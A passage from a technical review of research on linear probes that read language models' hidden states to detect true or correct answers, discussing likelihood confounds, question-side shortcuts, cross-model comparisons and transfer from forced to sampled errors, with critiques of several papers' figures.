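Some failures come mostly from the wording of the training statements rather than from likelihood. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with classifiers that use only the words of a statement, without access to the model. In one test, both are trained on statements like "eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" and tested on statements with "smaller". In the training statements, a claim is true exactly when the bigger number comes first, and in the test statements this rule is always wrong. The classifier that used only the words scored 0%. Marks and Tegmark's probe scored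 55% for the 70-billion-parameter model but only 7% for the 13-billion one, where it seems to have learned little beyond this rule.

Training on both "larger" and "smaller" statements removes the shortcut. The probes then classify Spanish translations with 97% accuracy in both models, compared with 49% for the classifier given only the words. Surface wording can't explain this transfer from numbers to vocabulary, but likelihood still might, because it correlates with truth more closely on the plain translations than on any other set.

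The experiments in which Marks and Tegmark added directions to the hidden states have the same weakness, since they also used the plain translations. Even the direction taken from likely and unlikely passages was surprisingly effective at making the models treat false statements as true, scoring 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.68 in the larger one. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood are closely linked in this set. Repeating the experiment on the negated translations would help separate the two.

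Testing a probe on negated statements also can't show whether it tracks truth or common belief. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial facts, so most educated people would accept nearly every true statement in their data. They acknowledge that a direction for "commonly believed" or "verifiable" would pass the same tests.

Their datasets contain no questions, either. They exclude "What country is Paris in? France" on the grounds that it is not a statement and has no truth value. A forced answer to a question usually has no natural negated version, so researchers need another way to control for likelihood.

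*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses a regression to control for likelihood in multiple-choice questions. It forces an option letter after the question, measures the log-probability the model assigns to that letter, and predicts the probe's score from the log-probability and the number of tokens. The paper then compares the residual, the part of the score the regression doesn't predict, between two groups of candidates on which correctness and the model's own judgement conflict. The difference was above zero in all 16 estimates. The regression removes only linear effects, so a curved relationship between likelihood and the probe's score could still contribute to the difference.

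### Directions for any answer and for the correct one

Forced answers to questions raise a further problem, which Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, demonstrate by comparing two ways to compute a direction. They place each candidate answer after its question and take the hidden state h(Q, A) at the last token, scaled to length 1. For a question Q with correct answer A⁺, the "standard" direction is the average over 50 questions of

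h(Q, A⁺) − h(Q, no answer)

while the "contrastive" direction is the average of

h(Q, A⁺) − the mean of h(Q, w) over the wrong answers w

To choose between candidates, they project each one's hidden state onto the direction and pick the highest score.

The standard direction compares a prompt that contains an answer with one that doesn't. Most of the difference is unrelated to correctness, because a wrong answer would also fill the empty space and change the last token. Armstrong and colleagues call this component "answer-ness". Every candidate has it, so it doesn't help distinguish them, and small variations in it, perhaps due to length or phrasing, can outweigh the part of the score that reflects correctness. The contrastive direction compares correct answers with wrong ones, and the subtraction removes the component they share. When every question has the same number of wrong answers,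 averaging these differences gives Marks and Tegmark's difference of means, except that Armstrong and colleagues rescale the hidden states first.

They tested both directions on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions where random guessing scores 25%. The baseline picks the option whose text has the highest length-normalised log-probability given the question.

| Model | Log-probability | Standard direction | Contrastive direction |
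|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The standard direction was more consistent from question to question than the other direction, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27–49 compared with 8–10. This was because it mostly measured the arrival of an answer, which happens with every question.

One layer of the Llama model is an exception, with 58.0% for the standard direction and 53.2% for the contrastive one. But the figures for that layer look unreliable, because picking the lowest contrastive score was right 54.0% of the time. Unless candidates had tied scores, the highest and lowest picks can't both be right on the same question, so the two contrastive percentages should add up to no more than 100, and they add up to 107.2.

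Armstrong and colleagues also used Qwen-2.5-1.5B to score 1,999 question-answer pairs from ARC-Challenge, one at a time. The contrastive direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. Every question appears with one correct answer and almost always three wrong ones, so recognising familiar questions would not help to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They also report that the correct answer outscored all three wrong ones on 69.3% of questions. This is very unlikely to be right, because the same model chose the correct answer only 61.1% of the time in the main test. The figure seems to be the AUROC misreported as a share of questions.

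Armstrong and colleagues originally took these results to mean that hidden states contain more information about correctness than models use in their answers. The current version of the paper, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reverses that conclusion in its abstract. It compares the direction with the model's output when the options have letters. The direction does worse than the best of these lettered baselines in all 36 comparisons, and its AUROC is below that of the output in every model. The abstract makes an exception for TruthfulQA.

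The gap between 0.693 and 0.578 therefore shows that the direction beats one weak way of reading the model's output. Scoring each option's text separately penalises a correct answer with unusual wording. Scoring the letters avoids this because each letter is a single short token whatever the option says. This doesn't affect the argument for subtracting wrong answers, which depends on how the two directions relate to each other and not on a baseline.

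The TruthfulQA exception also calls for some caution. In the earlier version, a direction computed from 50 TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy from 29–40% to 72–81% across five models. Likelihood is a poor guide to the truth on this benchmark because the wrong answers repeat popular misconceptions. But a direction computed from ARC-Challenge raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models, so most of the improvement depended on computing the direction from TruthfulQA's own answers. Some of it may come from the wording of the benchmark's true answers, which a direction fitted to 50 questions could pick up.

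### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

A researcher can force an answer to a question about which the model has learned nothing, as in the right-hand column of the four-cell table. The label still records whether that answer is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no grounds to treat it as either true or false, and a probe with only those two labels must still assign it one of them.

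To study such cases, they wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and mixed them with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They tested 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used conformal prediction to let each two-way probe, including one based on the difference of means, abstain. This method turns a score into a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. If the set did not contain exactly one label, they counted the verdict as "neither".

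The two-way probes still often confidently labeled the invented statements true or false. A high score from such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored knowledge supporting the statement. Probes that read only the last token also confidently labeled words such as "the" and "city" near the start of a sentence, before there was any claim to evaluate.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's alternative uses every token and combines three linear classifiers, one each for true, false and neither. It distinguished the three classes better than the two-way probes and generalised better to topics outside its training data. But the invented names may make part of the task easy, because a classifier could detect that "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string without assessing the claim. The "neither" label would then indicate unfamiliarity. The researchers say that their invented statements need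 further checks as stand-ins for facts a model doesn't know.

They also found that the direction for "true" is not the exact opposite of the direction for "false", and concluded that models don't represent truth and falsehood as two ends of one line. However, the "true" classifier has to separate true statements from both false and invented ones, so it may combine truth with familiarity, and the "false" classifier may likewise combine falsehood with familiarity. For example, let t be a direction for truth and k a perpendicular direction for familiarity, both of length 1. The two classifiers might learn t + k and −t + k, which are at right angles even though truth and falsehood are exact opposites along t. The result is good evidence for at least two separate signals, but one of them could be familiarity.

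### How far one truth direction carries

Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better between datasets in larger models, which they took as evidence that these models represent a more general notion of truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad are less optimistic about the usual probes. Their two-way probes lost accuracy when trained on one of three topics and tested on the others, even though all three topics use short statements in both plain and negated form. Their test is harder because it includes the invented statements, so the drop alone doesn't show that the direction separating true from false changed.

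In the earlier version of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues computed a direction from each of ARC-Challenge, high-school biology questions and TruthfulQA, and measured the cosine between them. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most cosines were below 0.17 and none was above about 0.31. They interpreted this as evidence that models keep separate directions for different kinds of correctness.

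Armstrong and colleagues' own transfer results make that claim doubtful. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the cosine between the ARC-Challenge and biology directions is below 0.16, yet the ARC-Challenge direction improved accuracy on the biology questions by 20 points over log-probability. The direction computed from the biology questions gave no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small, noisy set of biology examples, but such noise would also lower the cosine. Two directions can share a useful component and still have a low cosine if each also contains a lot that is specific to its training questions, such as vocabulary and answer length.

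The ARC-Challenge direction failed on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most natural continuation of an everyday description. Its accuracy was 11 to 27 points lower than that of log-probability. The right choice in HellaSwag is the plausible continuation, so the benchmark comes close to measuring likelihood, and a direction that had captured only likelihood from the science questions should have done better.

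## Probes trained on the model's own answers

Many researchers train probes on mistakes the model actually makes instead of invented ones, because those are the mistakes a probe will need to detect in everyday use. They have the model answer a few thousand questions, usually with greedy decoding, and grade each answer against a reference. They then record one hidden state per answer and fit a logistic regression to predict the grade from it. Models mostly answer familiar questions correctly and unfamiliar ones incorrectly, so a probe can predict most of these grades from familiarity alone. The choice of which token's hidden state to record affects what else the probe can detect.

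The earliest useful position for a probe is the last token of the question. The model computes the probabilities for the first answer token from this position, so its state there may already encode which answer is likely. But that state is the same whether the model then samples "Canberra" or "Sydney", so at best the probe can predict how often the model answers the question correctly.

A state taken from the answer can also depend on whether "Sydney" fits what the model has stored. But it can depend on how unlikely "Sydney" was, or just on the answer being "Sydney". Knowing that the answer was "Sydney" would be enough to predict the grade if the model gave this answer to many questions and was usually wrong.

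### The "I know" classifier

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They added one output to a language model, computed at the last token of the question, and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Their labels came from the model's success rate over 30 sampled answers, which is not quite the same as knowledge. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked a number at random.

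The researchers trained the whole model along with the new output, so the classifier isn't strictly a probe. Its performance shows what a model can learn to predict about its own success, whereas a probe on a fixed model shows what the hidden states already contain.

The largest model had 52 billion parameters. After training on trivia alone, its classifier had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on completing stories. It also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its probability rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. This rise is sensible, but a classifier of how hard a prompt would be for any model should also show it.

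Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tested it with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training data. They looked at the trivia questions that only one model answered correctly.

| Questions | Average score from A's classifier | Average score from B's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Only A answered correctly (650) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
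| Only B answered correctly (826) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each classifier scored the questions its own model could answer about 6 points higher on average. General difficulty can't explain this, since it would push both classifiers in the same direction. But a classifier trained on A's results could learn that A is good at history, for example, and recognize history questions from their wording, without using anything specific to A's hidden states.

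To check for this, the researchers trained both models to predict the same model's results. Both models reached an AUROC of 0.863 on A's results. On B's results, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846. So only B predicted its own success better than the other model did.

### Reading the answer itself

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on greedy answers from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without limiting the answers' length. In a response such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. The researchers call the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if altered the "exact answer tokens", and used a language model to find them.

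The table gives the AUROCs for instruction-tuned versions of two of the models. Those in the last column come from scoring each answer without a probe, by the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. WinoBias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model resolves pronouns.

| Model and dataset | End of question | Last token of response | Exact answer tokens | Lowest answer logit |
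|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, WinoBias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B, Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, WinoBias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Probes that read the exact answer tokens performed best in every row. But on TriviaQA, a probe that read the model's state before it generated the answer achieved about three quarters of the best probe's improvement over guessing. On mathematics it achieved about half, which makes sense if the model still has to work out the result after reading the question.

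The WinoBias rows are the clearest sign that the probes detect more than output confidence, since the logits there are barely better than guessing. But probes on the state at the end of the question do nearly as well as probes on the answer tokens, so much of the signal seems to be about which sentences are hard for the model.

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, report that classifiers trained at the first token of the output predict correctness with about 75% accuracy across six models. The baseline for comparison depends on how often each model is right. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, always predicting the more common grade gives 70% accuracy. The best classifier on the model's hidden states reached 76%, while asking the model how confident it was in its answer gave 79%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier beat the baseline by much more, with 78% against 57%.

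### Weak transfer between tasks

A probe that detects truth in general should still work when the task changes. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. The datasets included trivia, mathematics, film roles, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews. They scored each probe by the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so that a probe whose direction was reversed on the new task would still count as a success. This score can't fall below 0.5, so most scores being above 0.5 is only weak evidence of transfer.

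A better comparison is with the lowest answer logit, which needs no training. On a new dataset, the probes rarely had a higher AUROC than this baseline. The exceptions were mostly transfers between similar tasks, such as from one set of factual questions to another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness and no universal one.

At least part of this pattern may have a simpler explanation. A probe trained on one dataset may combine the model's confidence with clues about which of that dataset's questions are hard. Only the confidence would carry over to other tasks, where the logits already reveal it.

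### How much the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict, without access to Llama 3 8B, whether the model would answer a question correctly. The classifier's input was the question's embedding from a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

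Several features of the questions make this possible. A model may be stronger in science than in history, and it will get about half of all two-choice questions right by guessing. The reference answers may also be incomplete. For example, the only accepted answer to one question about Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", although he was also a mathematician. If incomplete references are more common in some domains, a probe can learn to predict bad grades there.

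Seo and colleagues compared this classifier with a small neural network trained on Llama's hidden states just before the answer. They then drew the training and test questions from different domains, so that neither classifier could rely on having learned which domains were hard.

| Dataset | Question only | Hidden state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
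| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

Changing the domains lowered the hidden-state classifier's AUROC by more than 0.15 on both datasets. The researchers treat the difference in the last column as the contribution of the model's self-awareness, but AUROCs aren't additive. A rise from 0.83 to 0.89 may reflect as much extra information as a larger rise from a lower starting point. Some cues in the question may also be misleading shortcuts while others are evidence of what the model knows. For example, a famous name makes a question look easy, and the model may know the answer because it has read a lot about that person.

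In the same experiments, a single measure of confidence sometimes did better than a classifier trained on the whole hidden state. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities it gave for the first token. On the original ParaRel split, this measure had an AUROC of 0.69, far below the classifier's. On new domains, it reached 0.73, slightly above the classifier's. Much of the classifier's original advantage must therefore have come from learning about the domains.

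A model's correctness can also be predicted from other models' records. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained one predictor on the past successes and failures of several models. Without further training, it outperformed predictors built specifically for models from other families. This suggests that much of what determines success is common to many models. A model's own hidden states may still contain some extra information, since a predictor can do well overall by capturing these common factors.

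### Wrong answers that the model recalls

The question-only experiments do not show whether a probe that does use the model's hidden states detects truth or successful recall. Cheang and colleagues argue that it detects recall, citing errors that rest on learned associations, such as giving "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace.

The researchers trained one probe to detect errors that rested on an association and another to detect errors without a strong association, each on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. On the last token, the probe for errors without a strong association had an AUROC of 0.93 in Llama 3 8B and 0.92 in Mistral 7B. The probe for errors that rested on an association had an AUROC of 0.69 and 0.63, even though it was trained on that kind of error.

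The geometry of the hidden states helps explain the difference. When a prompt asks for the birthplace of someone the model has learned nothing about, little information about that person reaches the last token. The hidden state then mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, so it resembles the states for other unknown people. By layer 25 of Llama, the average cosine similarity among these states was about 0.5. It was about 0.2 among the states for correct answers and also among those for associated errors, and these two groups overlapped. A probe can easily detect the tight cluster of unknown subjects, but associated errors don't form a similar cluster.

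Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. In the group of subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, they made up 14% of all answers and about 29% of the wrong ones, compared with only about 1% of the wrong answers in the group with the fewest views. A probe that relies on recall would therefore be weakest on the subjects people are most likely to ask about.

These results are less decisive than they may look. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject more strongly than a typical correct answer does, so the sorting builds in some resemblance to correct recall. Cheang and colleagues point out that the resemblance also appeared when they intervened on other parts of the model, which they did not use to sort the errors. Their geometric analysis uses only the end of the prompt, so it can't rule out a better signal at the answer tokens.

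Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, sorted the questions by how the answers varied, and trained probes to recognise each category from the hidden states of the greedy answer. The probes recognised questions that drew more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90) much better than questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). Choosing among the sampled answers with a correctness probe still improved accuracy, so that probe's scores can't have depended only on the question.

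A probe can also score a wrong answer higher when the model repeats it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on the answer tokens of Qwen2.5-7B's first replies and then left it unchanged. When the user asked the model to answer again, 81 of the TriviaQA errors remained errors. These came from 80 distinct questions, and the probe's score rose on 79 of them. The score also rose when the model switched to a correct answer and fell when the model abandoned one.

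Tran interprets the score as tracking how far the model persists with an answer. Likelihood may partly explain this, because the earlier reply remains in the conversation and makes the same words easier to predict. The likelihood of Qwen's answers often rose on the same turns. The finding held for Qwen on new questions and had some support from Llama 3 8B, but it did not hold for four other models.

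### A model's own states against another model's

If a probe trained on one model's hidden states predicts a second model's success as well as a probe trained on the second model's own states, the signal may have little to do with either model's memory. *Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), is the most careful test of this. They had Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answer three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They then recorded every model's hidden states at the last token of each question. To predict whether Llama would be right, for instance, they trained one linear probe on Llama's states and others on the states of Qwen, Gemma and a text-embedding model. All the probes used the same labels, which recorded whether Llama's answers were correct.

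On the full factual test sets, only Gemma's own states gave a reliable advantage. For Qwen and Llama, another model's states worked about as well, and Gemma's were usually the best substitute. In mathematics, no model's own states had an advantage.

The researchers suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly and agree on 80. Both are then right on 40, both are wrong on 40, and only one is right on the other 20. A probe that perfectly detected only whether the second model was right would still predict whether the first was right with an AUROC of 0.80.

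The same probe would be wrong on all 20 split questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where the two models disagreed. Retraining on those questions would have spoiled the test, because one model is right whenever the other is wrong, so a probe could learn to reverse the signal.

With this test, a model's own states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%, which seems to be a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

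share closed = (own AUROC − other AUROC) / (1 − other AUROC)

The plain differences in AUROC are smaller. In a version of the experiment that added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as another source of states, the three original models had advantages of 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged over layers, and two of the nine differences were not statistically significant. At the best layers, the advantages were 0.030 to 0.081.

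The absolute scores are also low. For Gemma on the TriviaQA questions where models disagree, the reported difference of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the other model's states and 0.53 for Gemma's own. On the full TriviaQA test set, they are about 0.73 and 0.75. Questions on which models disagree are hard to predict in any case, but most of what raised the probe's score on the full set did not help with them.

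The measured advantage may not come entirely from information in the target model's states. The other model's states may contain a signal about that model's own success, which would help a probe on ordinary questions but mislead it on split ones, and so could widen the gap. Either way, some model-specific information must exist, since two probes that read only general difficulty should do equally well on the split questions.

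The layers where the advantage appears suggest that this information comes from recall. The advantage is close to zero in early layers, becomes reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and then grows with depth. It shows no such trend in mathematics, where it stays near zero on the MATH dataset and is mostly negative on GSM1K, a set of school word problems.

Ashuach and colleagues take the mathematics result to mean that a problem's structure determines its difficulty for all models. The reading position may also matter, because the probe was given only the state from before the models wrote their working, which could run to 2,048 tokens. The GSM1K comparisons also rest on just 142 to 216 split problems per pair of models.

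In a further experiment, the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses [A], [B], and [C]", and trained probes on the target model's states for this text. On the factual datasets, these probes kept 54 to 75% of the original probes' improvement over guessing. They must have been detecting how familiar or difficult the topics were, rather than anything about an answer, because the text no longer contained a proper question.

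### What hidden states add to the other evidence

The words and probabilities of an answer can be informative too, so a high AUROC for a probe doesn't show that the hidden state is needed. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) therefore built a strong baseline from the text and format of the answer, the prompt, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They then measured how much adding a hidden-state probe improved it.

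The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In open recall, the model supplied the catalogue code for an attack technique or software weakness. In multiple choice, it picked one of four options. The probe was applied to the answer itself, averaging over the tokens of the code in open recall and using the letter of the chosen option in multiple choice. The last column gives the gain as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect AUROC.

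| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |

The gains on open recall are tiny mainly because the baseline was already close to perfect. An answer counted as wrong only if its code did not exist in the catalogue, so a real code for the wrong technique counted as correct. A classifier given only Qwen's codes had an AUROC of 0.98. The task therefore provides little evidence about whether hidden states encode the truth of an ordinary answer.

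The multiple-choice results are more informative. For both models, the probe alone was slightly better than the whole baseline, and combining the two was better than either alone. But part of Llama's gain arose because the baseline included the option Llama chose but not the explanation it usually wrote with it. Adding the full response to the baseline reduced Llama's gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387, or about 17% of the remaining distance, but hardly changed Qwen's.

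The results vary more when probes are compared with features of the prompt. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei compared probes at the end of the prompt with classifiers that used the question's words, length, topic, any year it mentioned and a rating of its obscurity. The margin of about 3 percentage points or less mentioned earlier is for Qwen3-1.7B on a set of 784 questions. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best prompt classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

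Size doesn't explain the contrast, because a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, larger than the Llama one, had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Refusals explain a small part of it. Llama refused to answer 63% of the PopQA questions, and the main analysis counted refusals as wrong, so the probe could have been predicting refusals. Excluding refusals still left margins of 20.8 and 17.7 points. Llama's probe also kept 81% of its advantage over always predicting the most common grade when Kazei applied it to a different set of factual questions.

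Kazei suggests that the cause may be a stage of Llama 3's training that teaches the model to refuse questions it tends to get wrong. A model trained this way has to estimate, before it starts writing, whether it is likely to answer correctly. But the two model families also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of this stage.

The results suggest that, in most of these models, probes that read the end of the question mainly detect familiarity and general difficulty. Part of the signal is also model-specific. This part is small in the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models that Ashuach and colleagues tested and apparently much larger in Llama 3.2 3B. It most likely comes from successful recall.

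Probes on the answer tokens detect something beyond the confidence visible in the output, as the multiple-choice gains show. They could be detecting whether the answer is true, or how strongly the model recalled it, if the output probabilities only partly reflect that. The best evidence for truth would be a clear separation between right and wrong answers that the model recalls equally strongly. The closest results here are the AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues found for associated errors. Even these might reflect the kind of fact in question, if the model confuses birthplaces more often than, say, native languages.

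## Whether probes trained on one kind of answer work on the other

Forced answers come with labels, so they are the easiest training data to obtain for a probe. But in everyday use, probes are applied to answers the model chose itself. Several research groups have trained probes on one kind of answer and tested them on the other, with results ranging from almost no loss in performance to complete failure.

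### Sampled and edited errors in three writing tasks

CH-Wang and colleagues made the fullest comparison. They had Llama 2 13B write news summaries, conversational replies, and restaurant descriptions from source material in the prompt, such as the news article or a list of the restaurant's attributes. They counted a response as wrong if any part of it contradicted the source or added information not in it, even true information, so these probes detect unsupported text rather than falsehood.

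For the "organic" errors, three annotators marked the unsupported words in responses sampled from the model. The "synthetic" errors started from reference responses written by people. For news, the researchers used an existing dataset in which people had edited the summaries to introduce mistakes. For the other two tasks, they changed the source instead of the response. For example, they deleted the attribute "pub" from a restaurant's list, so a description calling it a pub was no longer supported.

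Their probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states over the whole response and combines the predictions from every layer. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that contain an error) and recall (the share of responses with errors that the probe flags).

| Task | Sampled → sampled | Edited → sampled | Sampled → edited | Edited → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
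| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The first word in each heading is the kind of error in the training data, and the second is the kind in the test data. Training on edited errors lowers F1 on the model's real (sampled) errors by 0.09 to 0.19. This loss is more serious than it looks, because even a detector with no skill can get a high F1 when errors are common. CH-Wang and colleagues give two baselines for sampled errors, one that flags responses at random at the rate that works best and one that uses the length-normalised likelihood of the response. They also tested probes trained on sampled errors from each of the other tasks.

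| Task (sampled errors) | Probe trained on edited errors | Likelihood | Coin | Probes trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Conversation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.06–0.71 |

On the restaurant task, the probe trained on edited errors did no better than chance. In all three tasks, it scored within 0.02 of likelihood, which needs no training. The probe had therefore learned little that was more useful than likelihood, though this doesn't prove that it had learned to detect likelihood. For summaries and conversation, training on edited errors from the same task worked about as well as training on sampled errors from a different one.

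Transfer in the other direction was much better in two of the tasks, where probes trained on sampled errors scored within 0.05 of those trained on edited ones. On news summaries, however, the F1 was only 0.17. Half of the edited summaries contain an error, so flagging every summary would have scored 0.67, and the probe must have missed at least 80% of the errors. Because F1 depends on a fixed cutoff, the probe might still have ranked the summaries reasonably well but scored nearly all of them below the cutoff.

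CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that probes did worst on summaries because the edited set was annotated under different rules. The edited set was also smaller, with 1,778 summaries compared with 4,684 sampled ones, whereas the researchers matched training set sizes for the other two tasks. Only 28% of the sampled summaries contained an error, which would make a probe trained on them less likely to flag anything.

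Editing the source creates a different problem, because a probe could learn to associate strange sources with unsupported replies. One altered source, for example, describes Elvis Presley as one of the least well-known musicians of the 20th century. That association would be useless when the model makes a mistake about an ordinary source. Even the correct examples differ between the two kinds of data, because people wrote one set and the model wrote the other. The drop from 0.90 to 0.71 therefore can't be attributed to forcing alone.

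### From true and false statements to the model's own sentences

Azaria and Mitchell also tested their classifier, which was trained on statements with one fact swapped, on sentences written by a model. They had OPT-6.7b continue from true statements and kept 245 factual sentences. When Servedio and colleagues later repeated the experiment, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77 on these sentences, depending on the layer, but its accuracy was only 56 to 64% with the usual cutoff of 0.5. Choosing the cutoff on held-out sentences raised accuracy to 65 to 73%, and the chosen cutoffs averaged 0.79 to 0.89.

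The classifier therefore kept some of its ability to rank sentences, but it scored the model's own sentences too high. It may have relied partly on likelihood, which is usually high for sentences the model generates itself. Another possible explanation is that the model's mistakes were subtler than the random swaps in the training data.

The best layer changed as well. On the forced statements, layer 20 of OPT-6.7b gave the highest accuracy and the last layer one of the lowest. On the model's own sentences, the last layer had the highest AUROC, 0.77, compared with 0.72 for layer 20. A researcher who chose the layer using forced statements would therefore have picked a worse one for the model's own sentences.

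Servedio and colleagues then tried harder questions, which a model gets right about half the time. Classifiers trained on statements were 46 to 57% accurate on sentences generated from TruthfulQA questions, which is close to guessing. But classifiers trained on the generated sentences were no better, at 48 to 54%.

On sentences generated from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, probes trained on the forced statements were more accurate than probes trained on the generated sentences themselves. This was true at all five layers tested in each of two models, with accuracies, averaged over the five topics, of 53 to 59% compared with 49 to 54%. The statements outnumbered the generated SQuAD sentences by roughly eight to one or more, which may explain the difference. Since even the probes trained on SQuAD sentences failed, transfer can't account for much of the poor accuracy, which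 must come mainly from the models or the questions.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, had more success with a newer model. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for plain and negated statements, then applied them to trivia answers that the model had written. They sampled 20 answers to each question at temperature 1 and kept those that the probe rated more likely true than false. This left 80.3% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%.

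These figures imply that the probe kept 93% of the correct answers and removed only about 36% of the wrong ones. It called 80% of the answers true when 55% were, so it erred toward "true", as the classifier did on OPT's sentences. Bao and colleagues pooled the answers to all questions, so the probe could have raised accuracy just by rejecting answers to unfamiliar questions. They don't compare the probe with a filter based on likelihood, which would have shown whether the hidden states were needed.

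Two differences help explain why this probe succeeded where Servedio and colleagues' classifiers did not. Bao and colleagues kept only the questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, which are easier for any method that detects familiarity. They also used a stronger model, and model strength affects whether a truth direction carries over. When they trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes beat guessing on none of six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Llama 2 7B is one of the two models that Servedio and colleagues used.

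### Invented wrong answers and the model's own mistakes

Simhi and colleagues tested the errors that matter most for reading out stored knowledge, those where a model knows the answer but still gives a wrong one. Neither of the earlier experiments concentrates on these errors. The test set contained only known questions, and the probe had to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones (cell A from cell B in the four-cell table). The errors came from prompts that began with three wrongly answered questions.

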